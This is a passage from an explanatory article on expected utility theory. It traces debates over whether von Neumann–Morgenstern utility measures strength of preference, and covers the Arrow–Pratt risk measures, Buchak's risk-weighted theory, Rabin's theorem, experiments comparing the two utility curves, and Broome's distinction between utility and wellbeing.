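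The text supports both readings. "Estimating" something normally implies that it already exists, whereas the footnote suggests a definition. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, find the remarks on this point rather ambiguous.

In a later passage that supports the definition, von Neumann and Morgenstern ask whether a person might get some pleasure or displeasure from the act of taking a chance itself, which an average of utilities would leave out. They reply that they have practically defined utility as whatever one can average this way. They think nobody can formulate a separate "utility of gambling" within their axioms without contradiction. If someone's feelings about risk affect her ranking of lotteries and the ranking still satisfies the axioms, those feelings have already affected *u*. Because *u* can include her nervousness about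 risk, it is not a pure measure of how strongly she wants the prizes.

Fishburn's book gives two reasons why economists misunderstood the theory for about a decade. First, they had long associated the word "utility" with satisfaction, and when they called utility measurable, they had meant that one could compare strengths of preference. Several writers wished that von Neumann and Morgenstern had picked another word. Second, von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the axioms tersely. They also gave no proof until the second edition of their book in 1947.

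Bouyssou and Vansnick suggest that a coincidence made things worse. Economists traditionally assumed that marginal utility diminishes, which means that *v* flattens as wealth rises. They also generally assumed that people dislike risk, which means that *u* flattens too, so both curves had the same general shape. The curves in the table both flatten, though by different amounts.

The misunderstanding continued after the 1950s. Fishburn (1989) says he wrote *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, a long commentary on what the three editions of the book say about utility, partly because misleading statements about the theory continued to appear.

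### The index as a measure of satisfaction

According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern revived utility as a quantity almost as soon as economists had got rid of it. Unsurprisingly, people on both sides of the debate thought the old quantity had come back.

Bouyssou and Vansnick write that many supporters of expected utility at the time accepted that *u* was simply *v*, and cite Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage's 1948 article, *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*. Friedman and Savage wanted to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed a utility curve that flattens as income rises, then steepens, then flattens again. Someone on the lower flattening part will insure against losses, but may also accept an unfair bet with a small chance of a prize beyond the steep part.

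A curve like this can describe such a person's choices, and Friedman and Savage also suggested an explanation for its shape. The two flattening parts might correspond to different social classes, and the steep part to a rise from one class to the other. Money that makes a worker a little better off than other workers would add less and less to his utility, while money that lifts him out of the working class would add more and more.

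This explanation is about *v*, how much people want things, but the evidence from insurance and lottery tickets is about *u*. Suppose another worker's *v* is a straight line, so that every extra dollar matters to him as much as the last. He fears large losses and enjoys long shots, so he ranks lotteries exactly as the first worker does. The two have the same *u* and make the same choices, but the explanation about social classes is false for the second. Friedman and Savage's curve may fit the facts about gambling, but it doesn't show that people want to move up a class more than they want to move up within one.

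William Baumol opposed the new index in a 1951 article subtitled *An Ordinalist View*. He also understood it as an attempt to measure utility, and he objected that it might rank gambles differently from the person whose utility it was meant to measure. As it stands, this argument fails. The theorem guarantees that *u* ranks all lotteries as the person does if her preferences satisfy the axioms, and if they violate the axioms, there is no *u* for her. An ordinalist can reasonably object that independence or continuity is too demanding, but that objection concerns the axioms, not whether *u* measures satisfaction.

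### The index as a summary of choices

Friedman and Savage replied in 1952 in *The Expected-Utility Hypothesis and the Measurability of Utility*. They defended expected utility as a hypothesis about behaviour, which people's choices among risks could support or refute. Someone who knows a person's choices among simple lotteries can calculate *u* and use it to predict her choices among complicated ones. The prediction doesn't depend on whether *u* matches anything she feels.

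This is a good defence of expected utility as a scientific hypothesis, but it undermines part of the 1948 article. If *u* is only a device for predicting choices among risks, its steep part is not evidence about people's desire to rise in society. The reply also doesn't rule out strength of preference, since a theory can do without a quantity that exists.

Fishburn credits Robert Strotz's article *Cardinal Utility* (1953), among others, with clarifying the matter. Strotz contrasted the new index with the psychological quantity that earlier economists called utility. The contrast is correct as far as the axioms are concerned, since the theorem would hold even for a person who never felt satisfaction.

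Daniel Ellsberg made the most careful comparison of lottery-based utility and strength of preference in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), which grew out of his bachelor's thesis at Harvard. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, reports that later writers, including Fishburn, praised the article for explaining how the two kinds of cardinal utility differ in derivation and significance. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, say Ellsberg was the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the utility function. That may be slightly generous, since Strotz's article came out a year earlier and Fishburn also credits one by Jacob Marschak from 1950.

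Measuring utility in the older sense requires asking a person to compare satisfactions, while measuring it in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense requires offering her gambles. Because the procedures differ, it takes an argument to show that they measure the same quantity. It isn't enough that both results are cardinal and order outcomes alike. A child's age and height are both cardinal, and while she is growing they put her birthdays in the same order, but neither is an affine transformation of the other because she doesn't grow by the same amount every year.

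By 1958 Baumol had changed his mind. He now called von Neumann and Morgenstern's index "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", a description Fishburn repeats with approval. Baumol meant that the index is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, yet it is built only from a ranking. He also interpreted marginal utility as the rate at which a person would exchange money for probability. Even an ordinalist could accept this, because ordinalists already accept the same kind of rate between goods, such as loaves and apples. In the table, *u* rises from 0.50 to 0.55 between $30 and $35, so for this person, an increase from $30 to $35 for sure is as good as an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance of $100.

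The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* similarly describes the index as cardinal only because of its linear relation to lottery probabilities, and as not cardinal in any other context. That is a fair account of what the theorem supports, though some people's *u* and *v* may still happen to coincide.

Fishburn gives another example of a cardinal scale that comes from a ranking alone, without lotteries or strength of preference. Suppose each outcome has several components, such as a number of loaves and a number of apples, and we represent a person's ranking of the outcomes by giving each component a number and adding the numbers. Under suitable assumptions, the resulting scale is also unique up to a positive affine transformation.

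Suppose someone ranks baskets of *x* loaves and *y* apples by the product *xy*. The sum log *x* + log *y* represents the same ranking, since it equals log(*xy*). On this scale, a basket with two of each is exactly halfway between a basket with one of each and a basket with four of each. She may still prefer an even chance of the smallest or largest basket to the middle one, for instance if her *u* is the square root of *xy*. Her *u* for the three baskets is then 1, 2 and 4, so the lottery has an expected utility of 2.5, compared with 2 for the middle basket. These scales don't contradict each other, just as *u* and *v* don't. Each is cardinal relative to the chosen rule for combining numbers, whether that is averaging, adding or taking differences.

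### The fallacies in Luce and Raiffa

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) lists four mistakes that people make about the new utility.

1. *A person prefers one lottery to another because it has the higher expected utility.* Luce and Raiffa reply that this gets things backwards. We assign the lottery a higher utility because the person prefers it.
2. *Of two lotteries with the same expected utility, a cautious person should prefer the one whose utilities are less spread out.* But two lotteries with the same expected utility are equally good to her. The person in the table has the same expected utility from an even chance of $35 or about $25 as from an even chance of $100 or nothing. The average prize is about $30 in one case and $50 in the other. Her caution has already made itself felt, since she would give up $20 on average to avoid the larger spread.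 If we marked the riskier lottery down again, we would count her caution twice.
3. *If the difference in utility between A and B is greater than that between C and D, the person prefers the change from B to A more strongly than the change from D to C.* This is the step from *u* to *v*. In the table *u* rises by 0.55 from $0 to $35 and by only 0.45 from $35 to $100, but the person would say that the second change is the bigger one.
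4. *One can compare utilities between people.* The theorem gives each person a scale with its own arbitrary zero and unit, and provides nothing to match one person's unit to another's.

It is an error to derive any of these four claims from the axioms, but not all of them are false. The third is true of a person whose *u* and *v* coincide, and a Bernoullian thinks that every rational person is like that. Luce and Raiffa show that the Bernoullian needs a further premise, but not that the premise is wrong.

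The first also needs some care, because people do use utility to make up their minds. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, describes how this works. A manager who can't decide between two complicated plans begins with simpler comparisons that she feels sure about. She converts these into utilities, uses them to calculate each plan's expected utility, and adopts the plan with the higher one. In an obvious sense, she prefers that plan because its expected utility is higher. Luce and Raiffa can accept this, since the numbers still come from her preferences, in this case her preferences in the simpler comparisons.

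Fishburn also disagrees in that survey with behavioural scientists who insist that only choices reveal preferences. He counts a person's answers to questions about what she prefers as evidence too. This matters for *v*, because it is hard to see what choice could directly show that she prefers coffee to milk more strongly than she prefers tea to coffee.

### Whether strength of preference exists

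At the Paris conference of 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais argued that a theory of risk must take account of four things, which Bouyssou and Vansnick list. One is the psychological value of money, which he defined without reference to gambling. The others are the way people distort probabilities, the average of the psychological values in a lottery, and the dispersion of those values around that average.

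Allais used this list against the supporters of expected utility. If *u* is the same as *v*, as many of them believed, a person who maximizes expected utility looks only at the average of her psychological values and ignores their dispersion. Allais considered this far too restrictive, and at best true as a limiting case. He had in mind people like the one who takes $35 instead of the lottery.

The argument is sound against anyone who identifies *u* with *v*. Bouyssou and Vansnick describe two replies from supporters of expected utility. In one, Luce and Raiffa, and later Fishburn, stopped identifying *u* with *v*. They saw no reason for the two to be equal, because *u* represents a ranking of lotteries and *v* represents comparisons between differences. On their view, *u* already includes the effects of both the psychological value of money and its dispersion.

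Bouyssou and Vansnick, for example, would rather have 500,000 francs for sure than an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing, so *u*(500,000) is more than halfway from *u*(0) to *u*(1,500,000). As with Rome earlier, the choice alone doesn't show how much of that preference comes from how much they value the money and how much from a dislike of risk.

In 1954, Savage denied that there is a function *v* for outcomes without risk, or at least that anyone could determine it in practice. If he was right, Allais's objection does not apply, because there are no psychological values whose dispersion one could ignore.

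But people do seem to make the comparisons in question. The ordinalist economist Lionel Robbins admitted that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* treats this as a problem that Lange had solved twenty years earlier, when he pointed out that people's behaviour reveals only how they rank things. Lange's point gives an economist who studies only behaviour a reason to leave Robbins's comparison out of the theory, but it doesn't show that Robbins was wrong about how strong his preferences were.

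Some theorists have looked for a connection between strength of preference and behaviour. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), the philosopher Patrick Suppes held that a utility function represents differences in preference and is still empirically related to choices. They present this view as a major departure from ordinalism, and note that economists have remained reluctant to accept cardinal utility despite von Neumann and Morgenstern's work.

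Fishburn mentions one such connection, the frequency of choice, in his 1968 survey. In theories by Suppes and the economist Gérard Debreu, a person doesn't always choose the same way, but chooses *x* over *y* with some probability. Under certain assumptions, one can assign numbers to the options so that a larger difference corresponds to a higher probability. If she chooses tea over coffee 60% of the time and coffee over milk 90% of the time, the difference between coffee and milk is larger than the difference between tea and coffee.

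This gives a cardinal scale without lotteries and without asking anyone how she feels, but it probably doesn't measure strength of preference in general. Almost everyone offered $10 or $11 takes the $11 every time, though few people care much about the extra dollar. How often people choose one option over another seems to depend on how easy the options are to compare as well as on how much is at stake.

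### When the two functions coincide

Allais maintained for decades that if a von Neumann–Morgenstern function *u* exists for someone, it must be the same as her *v*, apart from the zero and unit. In 1985 he published a theorem to this effect. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject it, and give the exact condition under which the two functions coincide.

To state the condition, they suppose that a person can compare strengths of preference between lotteries as well as between outcomes. Let *V* be a function whose differences represent these comparisons, and let *U* be a linear function that represents her ranking of the same lotteries, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Then *U* and *V* are the same up to a positive affine transformation if and only if, for all lotteries *p* and *q*, she judges the step from *q* to an even chance of *p* or *q* to be as large as the step from that even chance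 to *p*.

If the two steps are always equal, *V* gives an even mixture of *p* and *q* the average of their two values. Mixing again gives the corresponding weighted averages for quarters, eighths and so on. Since *V* always rises with the chance of the better lottery, the same holds for every proportion in between, so *V* is linear. *V* also ranks lotteries as *U* does, so by the uniqueness part of the theorem it is a positive affine transformation of *U*. Conversely, if *V* is a positive affine transformation of *U*, it gives an even mixture the average of the two values, so the two steps are equal.

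The person in the table does not satisfy the condition. An even chance of $100 or nothing is as good to her as $30, so its value on the *V* scale is 0.40. Getting the lottery ticket moves her up by 0.40, and then exchanging it for $100 moves her up by another 0.60, whereas the condition requires both increases to be 0.50.

Her preferences are nonetheless consistent. We can define *V* for any lottery by raising its expected *u* to the power 1/0.76. This agrees with *v* on all sums of money, and it ranks lotteries exactly as expected *u* does, because raising numbers to a positive power doesn't change their order. Her case contradicts Allais's theorem, because she has a von Neumann–Morgenstern function and a different measure of strength of preference for every lottery, and both are cardinal.

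Bouyssou and Vansnick distinguish what the condition is from whether people satisfy it and how it can help someone decide. Experimenters have tried to find out whether people satisfy it by measuring both curves in the same people. A Bernoullian who wants to equate *u* and *v* has to defend the condition as a requirement of rationality, and explain why it is irrational for getting the ticket to be a smaller step for someone than exchanging it for the prize.

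## Attitudes to risk and whether they can be separated from utility

Suppose you are indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The lottery gives you four oranges on average, so economists would call you risk-averse. But perhaps you just don't have much use for eight oranges. If going from none to three matters as much to you as going from three to eight, then choosing the lottery over the three oranges gives you an even chance of ending up better or worse off by the same amount. You could be indifferent to that without disliking risk.

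Your *u* for oranges flattens whether you tire of oranges or dislike gambling, so you can't tell from its shape alone which of these explains your choice. The example comes from *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1982).

### The Arrow–Pratt measure

In the 1960s the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statistician John Pratt worked out how to measure the curvature of *u*. Let *u*′(*x*) be the slope of the curve at *x*, which is the marginal utility of money, and let *u*″(*x*) be the rate at which the slope changes. The Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion is

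*A*(*x*) = −*u*″(*x*)/*u*′(*x*).

Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of *u*, so every positive affine transformation of *u* gives the same *A*. A straight line has *A* = 0, and a curve that steepens has a negative *A*. *A* still depends on the unit of money. Raskin and Cochran explain in the *Western Journal of Agricultural Economics* that a value of 0.0001 per dollar means that marginal utility falls by 0.01% with each extra dollar.

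A person's *certainty equivalent* for a lottery is the sure sum she finds just as good as the lottery, and her *risk premium* is the lottery's average payoff minus that sum. Pratt showed that the risk premium for a small fair bet is about half the bet's variance times *A*. A coin toss to win or lose $100 has a variance of 10,000, so someone with *A* = 0.0001 would pay about 50 cents to avoid it, and about $50 to avoid a toss for $1,000.

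Fishburn lists several equivalent ways of saying that Jane is more risk-averse than Tom. Jane's *A* is at least as high as Tom's at every level of wealth, her risk premium is at least as high for every lottery, or her *u* is a concave function of his, meaning that a plot of her *u* against his never gets steeper as his rises. Multiplying *A* by wealth gives a measure without a unit, which is 1 at every level of wealth for Bernoulli's logarithm and ½ for Cramer's square root.

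*A* depends only on *u*, although the name "risk aversion" suggests that it measures how much someone dislikes risk. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, calls it strange that economists equate risk aversion with diminishing marginal utility. Someone who loves the thrill of gambling can still care less about each extra pound as she gets richer, and someone else may value each extra pound equally but still shy away from risks.

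### Measuring *u* against *v*

Dyer and Sarin's solution is to compare *u* with strength of preference. They define a second measure of curvature, *m*(*x*) = −*v*″(*x*)/*v*′(*x*), which shows how quickly extra units lose their value to the person when no risk is involved. If *A* is greater than *m*, she is *relatively risk-averse*. If the two are equal, she is relatively risk-neutral, and if *A* is smaller, relatively risk-prone. (Confusingly, economists also use "relative risk aversion" for the Arrow–Pratt measure multiplied by wealth, which has nothing to do with *v*.)

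The woman in the previous section's example put $40 halfway between $0 and $100 in strength of preference, but was indifferent between $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. For her, *A*(*x*) = 0.424/*x* and *m*(*x*) = 0.244/*x*, so a little over half of the curvature of *u* is already present in *v*. Her risk premium divides similarly. The lottery pays $50 on average and she values it at $30, so the premium is $20. The first $10, from $50 down to her midpoint of $40, arises because each extra dollar is worth less to her. Dyer and Sarin call the other $10, from $40 down to $30, the relative risk premium.

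You can be risk-averse by the Arrow–Pratt measure and yet relatively risk-prone. This would be true if you thought that two oranges were halfway in value between none and eight, but found the lottery as good as three. Someone who ranks gambles by their average payoff is risk-neutral by the Arrow–Pratt measure, but she is relatively risk-prone if her *v* is the square root of money. Each extra dollar adds less value for her, but her taste for risk offsets this.

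Dyer and Sarin hoped that the relative attitude would be simpler than the Arrow–Pratt one. Businesspeople's utility curves often have an S shape, flattening for gains and steepening for losses as they approach the status quo from below. Dyer and Sarin suggested that *v* may have this shape while the person's relative attitude to risk stays the same throughout. They also conjectured that a person in a given role has the same relative attitude to risk whatever is at stake. If so, a car buyer who can answer questions about lotteries over price but not over appearance could work out her relative attitude from her answers about price and apply it to her *v* for appearance.

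All this requires measuring *v* without using *u*. Using lotteries to define which of two preferences is stronger, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did with tea, coffee and milk, makes everyone relatively risk-neutral by definition. Asking what someone would pay for each change introduces money as a second good, and works only if the strength of her preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on how much money she has left. That leaves introspection, which Dyer and Sarin acknowledge nobody can verify by watching her choose.

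Sarin (1982), in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, shows that *u* does measure strength of preference if the strength of a person's preference between prizes for heads on a coin toss doesn't depend on the prize for tails. The woman with the $30 and $40 midpoints violates this condition, because she cares more about the prize for heads when it would make $100 certain. Raising that prize from $0 to $100 moves her up by 0.40 on the scale of *v* if tails pays nothing, and by 0.60 if tails pays $100.

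### Allais's psychological value

Like Dyer and Sarin, Allais separated the value of money from the attitude to risk, but he gave up expected utility, which they keep while adding *v* as a second function. Allais called *v* psychological value and connected it with the smallest differences a person can notice.

Fishburn's article *Expected Utility: An Anniversary and a New Era* (1988) gives Allais's formula. The value of a lottery *p* is

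*V*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*x*)*v*(*x*) + θ(*p*\*),

where *p*\* describes how the psychological values in the lottery are spread around their average. If θ is always zero, this is Bernoulli's theory. Allais argued that θ should depend at least on the variance of the values and on whether their longer tail is on the good or the bad side. In the woman's lottery the average of *v* is 0.50, and she finds the lottery as good as $30, for which *v* is 0.40, so θ is −0.10.

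If θ were unrestricted, one could choose any *v* and use θ to account for the choices that *v* does not explain. Allais requires that raising the psychological value of every outcome by the same amount raise the value of the lottery by that amount. Many forms of θ meet this requirement, so one can learn little about a particular person from the theory until someone has measured her *v* separately.

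Expected utility can sometimes satisfy the restriction too. In work that Dyer and Sarin cite, David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be the same at every level of *v*. Apart from the risk-neutral case, this makes *u* an exponential function of *v*, such as −*e*^(−*kv*) for someone relatively risk-averse. Adding the same amount to every *v* then multiplies all her utilities by the same factor, and the lottery's value on the scale of *v* rises by that amount. She maximizes expected utility and also cares about the spread of her psychological values, so caring about the spread is not by itself a reason to reject the axioms.

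### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that attitudes to risk belong neither in *u* nor in a correction for spread. On her theory an agent has utilities, probabilities and a third thing, a risk function *r*, which determines how much weight she gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a lottery that gives a high prize with probability *p* and a low one otherwise, the value is

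*u*(low) + *r*(*p*)[*u*(high) − *u*(low)].

She is sure to get at least the low prize, and has a chance *p* of the improvement from low to high. The function *r* rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula is expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is smaller than *p*, she gives the improvement less weight than its probability. With more than two outcomes, the formula starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each further improvement in utility, weighted by *r* of the probability of getting at least that much.

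The mathematics predates Buchak's work. Fishburn's anniversary article describes a 1982 version by the economist John Quiggin, which at first required a probability of ½ to have a weight of ½, and a 1987 version by Menahem Yaari, in which *u* is the amount of money. Buchak's contribution is the philosophical argument that people who weigh improvements in this way are rational, and that *r* describes how they pursue what they value rather than how much they value it.

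If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the value of a lottery is the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it, which is a fairly cautious way to evaluate gambles. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of 2 units or 0 and takes 1 unit for sure. If she has this *r* and a linear utility function, *u*(*x*) = *x*, the lottery is worth ¼ × 2 = 0.5 to her and the sure unit is worth 1, so she is right to refuse. She would also refuse if she maximized expected utility with the concave *u*(*x*) = √*x*, because the lottery would have an expected utility of ½ × √2 ≈ 0.71 and the sure unit would have 1.

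More choices of this kind don't help. For any chance *p* of 2 units, otherwise nothing, both theories give a certainty equivalent of 2*p*². They come apart only when the worst prize changes:

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent with *u* = √*x* and *r*(*p*) = *p* | Certainty equivalent with *u* = *x* and *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 2 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% chance of 2, otherwise 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
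| Even chance of 2 or 1 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

If someone offers her a sure 1.3 units instead of the last lottery, Buchak's theory predicts that she takes the units, while the other theory predicts that she takes the lottery. So a single refusal doesn't distinguish a concave *u* from a cautious *r*, but a richer set of choices can.

It can do this because an agent with a curved *r* violates independence. With *u* = *x* and *r*(*p*) = *p*², she prefers 0.6 units for sure to an even chance of 2 or 0. Now suppose she has a half chance of 2 units and otherwise gets one of these two options. If that option is the 0.6 units, the mixture is worth 0.6 + ¼ × 1.4 = 0.95. If it is the lottery, she has a 75% chance of 2 units, which is worth 2 × 0.5625 ≈ 1.13, so she now prefers the lottery.

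This also limits what Buchak's theory can separate. If an agent satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, her *r* must be a straight line, and Buchak's *u* is the same as theirs. The woman with the two midpoints is such an agent, so Buchak's formula also puts $30 halfway between $0 and $100. We can find her dislike of risk only by asking her about *v*.

### The expected-utility theorist's reply

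Someone who thinks rational agents maximize expected utility can first reply that *u* was never meant to measure the value of outcomes apart from risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that decision theorists now typically interpret utility as a measure of preference, which must include preferences between uncertain prospects. On this interpretation *u* already reflects the agent's caution, as Luce and Raiffa said. This is a good answer to the complaint that expected utility has no room for caution. But no *u* captures all the choices of an agent with a curved *r*, so the reply doesn't show that she is irrational.

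A better objection concerns her choices over time. Suppose the agent above will learn whether she has won 2 units, and if she hasn't, will choose between 0.6 and the even chance. Beforehand she wants to gamble, since she values that plan at 1.13 and the plan to take the 0.6 at 0.95. But she can foresee that she will take the 0.6. She would therefore give up 0.1 units now to bind herself to gambling, although she could have the same gamble without giving up anything if she stuck to her plan. *Why MEU?* points out that almost all violations of the axioms can lead to dominated plans like this one. Buchak's defender can answer that a rational agent sticks to her plans, or that giving up the 0.1 is reasonable when her later self will have a different view. The objection is only as strong as the assumption that a rational agent must decide afresh at every stage.

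A more familiar argument appeals to the long run. An agent who keeps choosing 0.6 units over an even chance of 2 or 0 will have 600 units after a thousand choices, whereas gambling would almost certainly have given her about 1,000. But Buchak's formula also implies that she should gamble if she considers the thousand gambles as a package. The total is very likely to be close to 1,000, and even with *r*(*p*) = *p*² the package is worth about 982. The long run therefore gives her a reason to accept a gamble only if it is one of many that she considers together.

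The remaining reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, for example by counting disappointment as part of getting nothing when one could have had a sure prize. *Why MEU?* gives this reply and treats a desire for predictability as coherent. The agent's dislike of risk is then part of what she wants, and *u* can include it.

### Rabin's theorem

In a different kind of argument, the economist Matthew Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that the curvature of *u* can't plausibly explain why people turn down modest bets. He considered people who maximize the expected utility of their total wealth. If such a person is risk-averse, *u* must be concave, which is usually taken to mean that a dollar is worth less to her when she is richer.

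Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at any level of wealth. The next $110 must then add less to her utility than the last $100 she already has. Because *u* is concave, the last $100 adds at most ten-elevenths as much as the last $110. Each successive $110 therefore adds at most ten-elevenths as much as the one before it.

This has drastic consequences. Call the value of the next $110 one step. All the money in the world above her present wealth is worth at most

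1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 steps.

The last $110 she owns is worth at least 1.1 steps, the $110 before that at least 1.21, and so on. The last eight of these amounts, $880 in total, are worth at least 12.6 steps, so she must refuse an even chance of losing $880 or winning any sum, however large. The online notes *anomalies in expected utility theory* give a similar example, in which she turns down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1 billion.

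The argument works even if she would accept the small bet as a millionaire. If she would refuse it at every level of wealth from $770 below her present one to $11,000 above it, she still won't risk $880 on a coin toss for less than about $2 million. At the top of that range, another $110 would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. Almost nobody's use for money falls off that quickly. According to the same notes, clients of a bank's private wealth division, whose median wealth was above $10 million, faced a bet of this sort, and 71% of them turned it down.

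Buchak's theory can account for someone who refuses the small bet and accepts large ones, provided she considers each bet on its own. If her *u* is a straight line and *r*(½) = 0.45, the small bet is worth −100 + 0.45 × 210 = −$5.50, so she refuses it. She would still risk $1,000 for any prize above about $1,222. Rabin suspected that the explanation was instead loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, but the theorem does not show which explanation is right.

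Rabin's theorem doesn't refute von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms either, because they don't require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. A *u* defined over gains and losses that bends sharply at zero may represent a person's choices very well. But this *u* no longer measures the marginal value of wealth, since the utility she gets from a given fortune depends on how much she started with. The theorem rules out only the combination of three claims: that people maximize the expected utility of total wealth, that they refuse small favourable bets over a range of wealth levels, and that *u* measures what an extra dollar is worth to them. It leaves open whether *u* measures this for large stakes.

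The theorem also doesn't establish how many people have the preferences in question. Lipman and Attema (2019), in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, said that nobody had fully tested the pattern within the same individuals, and they ran such a test with health instead of money.

### Experiments that measure both curves

If *v* exists and introspection can measure it, researchers can compare it with *u* in the same people. Several decision theorists studied how the two are related in the early 1980s, including Roman Krzysztofowicz in *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement* (1983).

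In the largest of these studies, *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, Smidts (1997) questioned 253 farmers in two consecutive years about prices for their products, a real risk in their business. The data clearly rejected a linear relation between *u* and *v* in favour of the exponential one that Bell and Raiffa had recommended. The farmers differed a great deal, and, surprisingly, most were relatively risk-prone. Smidts found no significant change in this attitude from one year to the next, though individual farmers' attitudes may still have changed.

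*u* and *v* appear to be different quantities, but measurements of *u* were inconsistent. Different lotteries gave different curves for the same person, which should be impossible if she maximizes expected utility. According to *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007), these discrepancies were as large as the differences between *u* and *v*. Some researchers, including Krzysztofowicz, suggested giving up on expected utility for this purpose.

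Abdellaoui and his colleagues used prospect theory instead. This is a theory of how people in fact choose, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. For two prizes that are both gains, it has the same formula as Buchak's, with a weighting function *w* in place of *r*. Earlier studies had found that people on average give a probability of ⅓ about its proper weight, but treat ⅔ as if it were only about 0.51. (Buchak's *r* is meant to be rational, whereas *w* only has to fit the data.)

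They interviewed 50 economics students individually at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, near Paris, and excluded three who gave erratic answers. Each student first named the sum *t*₁ that would make a ⅓ chance of *t*₁, otherwise 1,000 francs, as good as a ⅓ chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000. The next question replaced the 5,000 francs with *t*₁ and asked for *t*₂, and so on up to *t*₆. In every question, the increase in the larger prize has to make up for the same loss, 1,000 francs instead of 2,000, at the same probabilities. So the steps from 5,000 to *t*₁, from *t*₁ to *t*₂ and so on must be equal in utility, however the student weighs a ⅓ chance.

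The students also answered questions with no lotteries in them. Starting from *t*₁, they named the sum that they preferred to *t*₁ exactly as strongly as they preferred *t*₁ to 5,000 francs, and continued upward in the same way. These were the average answers, in francs (there were about six to the dollar):

| Steps above 5,000 francs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From lotteries | 8,048 | 11,002 | 14,244 | 18,023 | 22,165 | 26,810 |
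| From strength of preference | 8,048 | 11,482 | 15,076 | 19,268 | 24,210 | 30,161 |

Both curves flatten slightly, since the steps generally get wider. None of the differences between them is statistically significant, but all five later sums are 4% to 13% higher in the second row. Abdellaoui and colleagues think the students gave too much weight to the first step because they kept returning to it, and that this hardly affects the shape of the curve.

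The two sets of questions were so similar that the students might have answered both by the same rule of thumb, so the experimenters also asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents, which require a different kind of answer. The results again agreed with both curves when the chance of the better prize was ⅓, but not when it was ⅔. The students valued a ⅔ chance of *t*₆, otherwise 5,000 francs, at 13,329 francs on average. Under expected utility, this sum should have a utility of 0.67, the same as *t*₄, but *t*₄ was about 18,000. With a weight of 0.51 in place of ⅔, the discrepancy was no longer significant. This correction changes the estimated shape of utility a great deal. When the experimenters fitted power functions to the ⅔ answers, the median exponent was −0.33 under expected utility, which gives a curve that levels off towards a ceiling, and 0.77 under prospect theory, which gives one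 not far from straight. That fits Rabin's suspicion that much of the apparent curvature of utility is something else.

Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder had obtained a similar result for health in 1999. They asked about the percentage of time spent with migraine and found that strength of preference and certainty equivalents agreed once they analysed the answers with prospect theory.

The agreement in the Cachan experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. The stakes were hypothetical because the sums were too large to pay out, and the weights came from other people in earlier studies. The experiment compared group averages because the answers were too noisy to yield significant results for individuals. With 47 students whose answers varied widely, a test can easily miss a moderate difference. An average can also hide people like the woman with the two midpoints if others deviate in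 the opposite direction, as most of Smidts's farmers did.

The utility that agreed with *v* was prospect theory's, not von Neumann and Morgenstern's. People who weight a probability of ⅔ as if it were 0.51 violate independence, so strictly speaking they have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. An experimenter who assumed expected utility would have concluded from these students that *u* and *v* are the same if he had used only the ⅓ lotteries, and that they are different if he had used only the ⅔ lotteries.

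## Broome on utility and a person's good

The students in Cachan judged how strongly they preferred one sum of money to another, which differs from judging how much good the money would do them. Someone may want above all for a forest near her home to survive for centuries after her death. If it does, she gets what she most wanted, but it is hard to see how the forest's survival after her death makes her better off. A person's *good*, or wellbeing, is how well off she is, and many economists take von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to measure it. John Broome, a philosopher and former economics professor, has argued since 1991 that many of them do so because "utility" has two meanings.

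### One word for two things

Economists who judge policies often use a social welfare function, *W*(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ), which assigns a value to a state of affairs from the utilities of the *n* people in it. They call the function utilitarian if it adds up the utilities. Utilitarians judge how good things are by adding up everyone's wellbeing, so *u*₁ here must be the first person's wellbeing.

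In the theory of consumers, markets and games, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. Broome points out in *Lessons from economics* that a person's preferences maximize utility in this sense by definition, whatever she prefers and whether or not it is good for her.

Economists used "utility" to mean a person's good before they used it for a function that represents preferences. In his 1991 article, Broome notes that the older meaning has persisted alongside the newer one. He would keep the word for the function, since English already has "good", "wellbeing" and "benefit" for a person's good, and "better for" to make comparisons.

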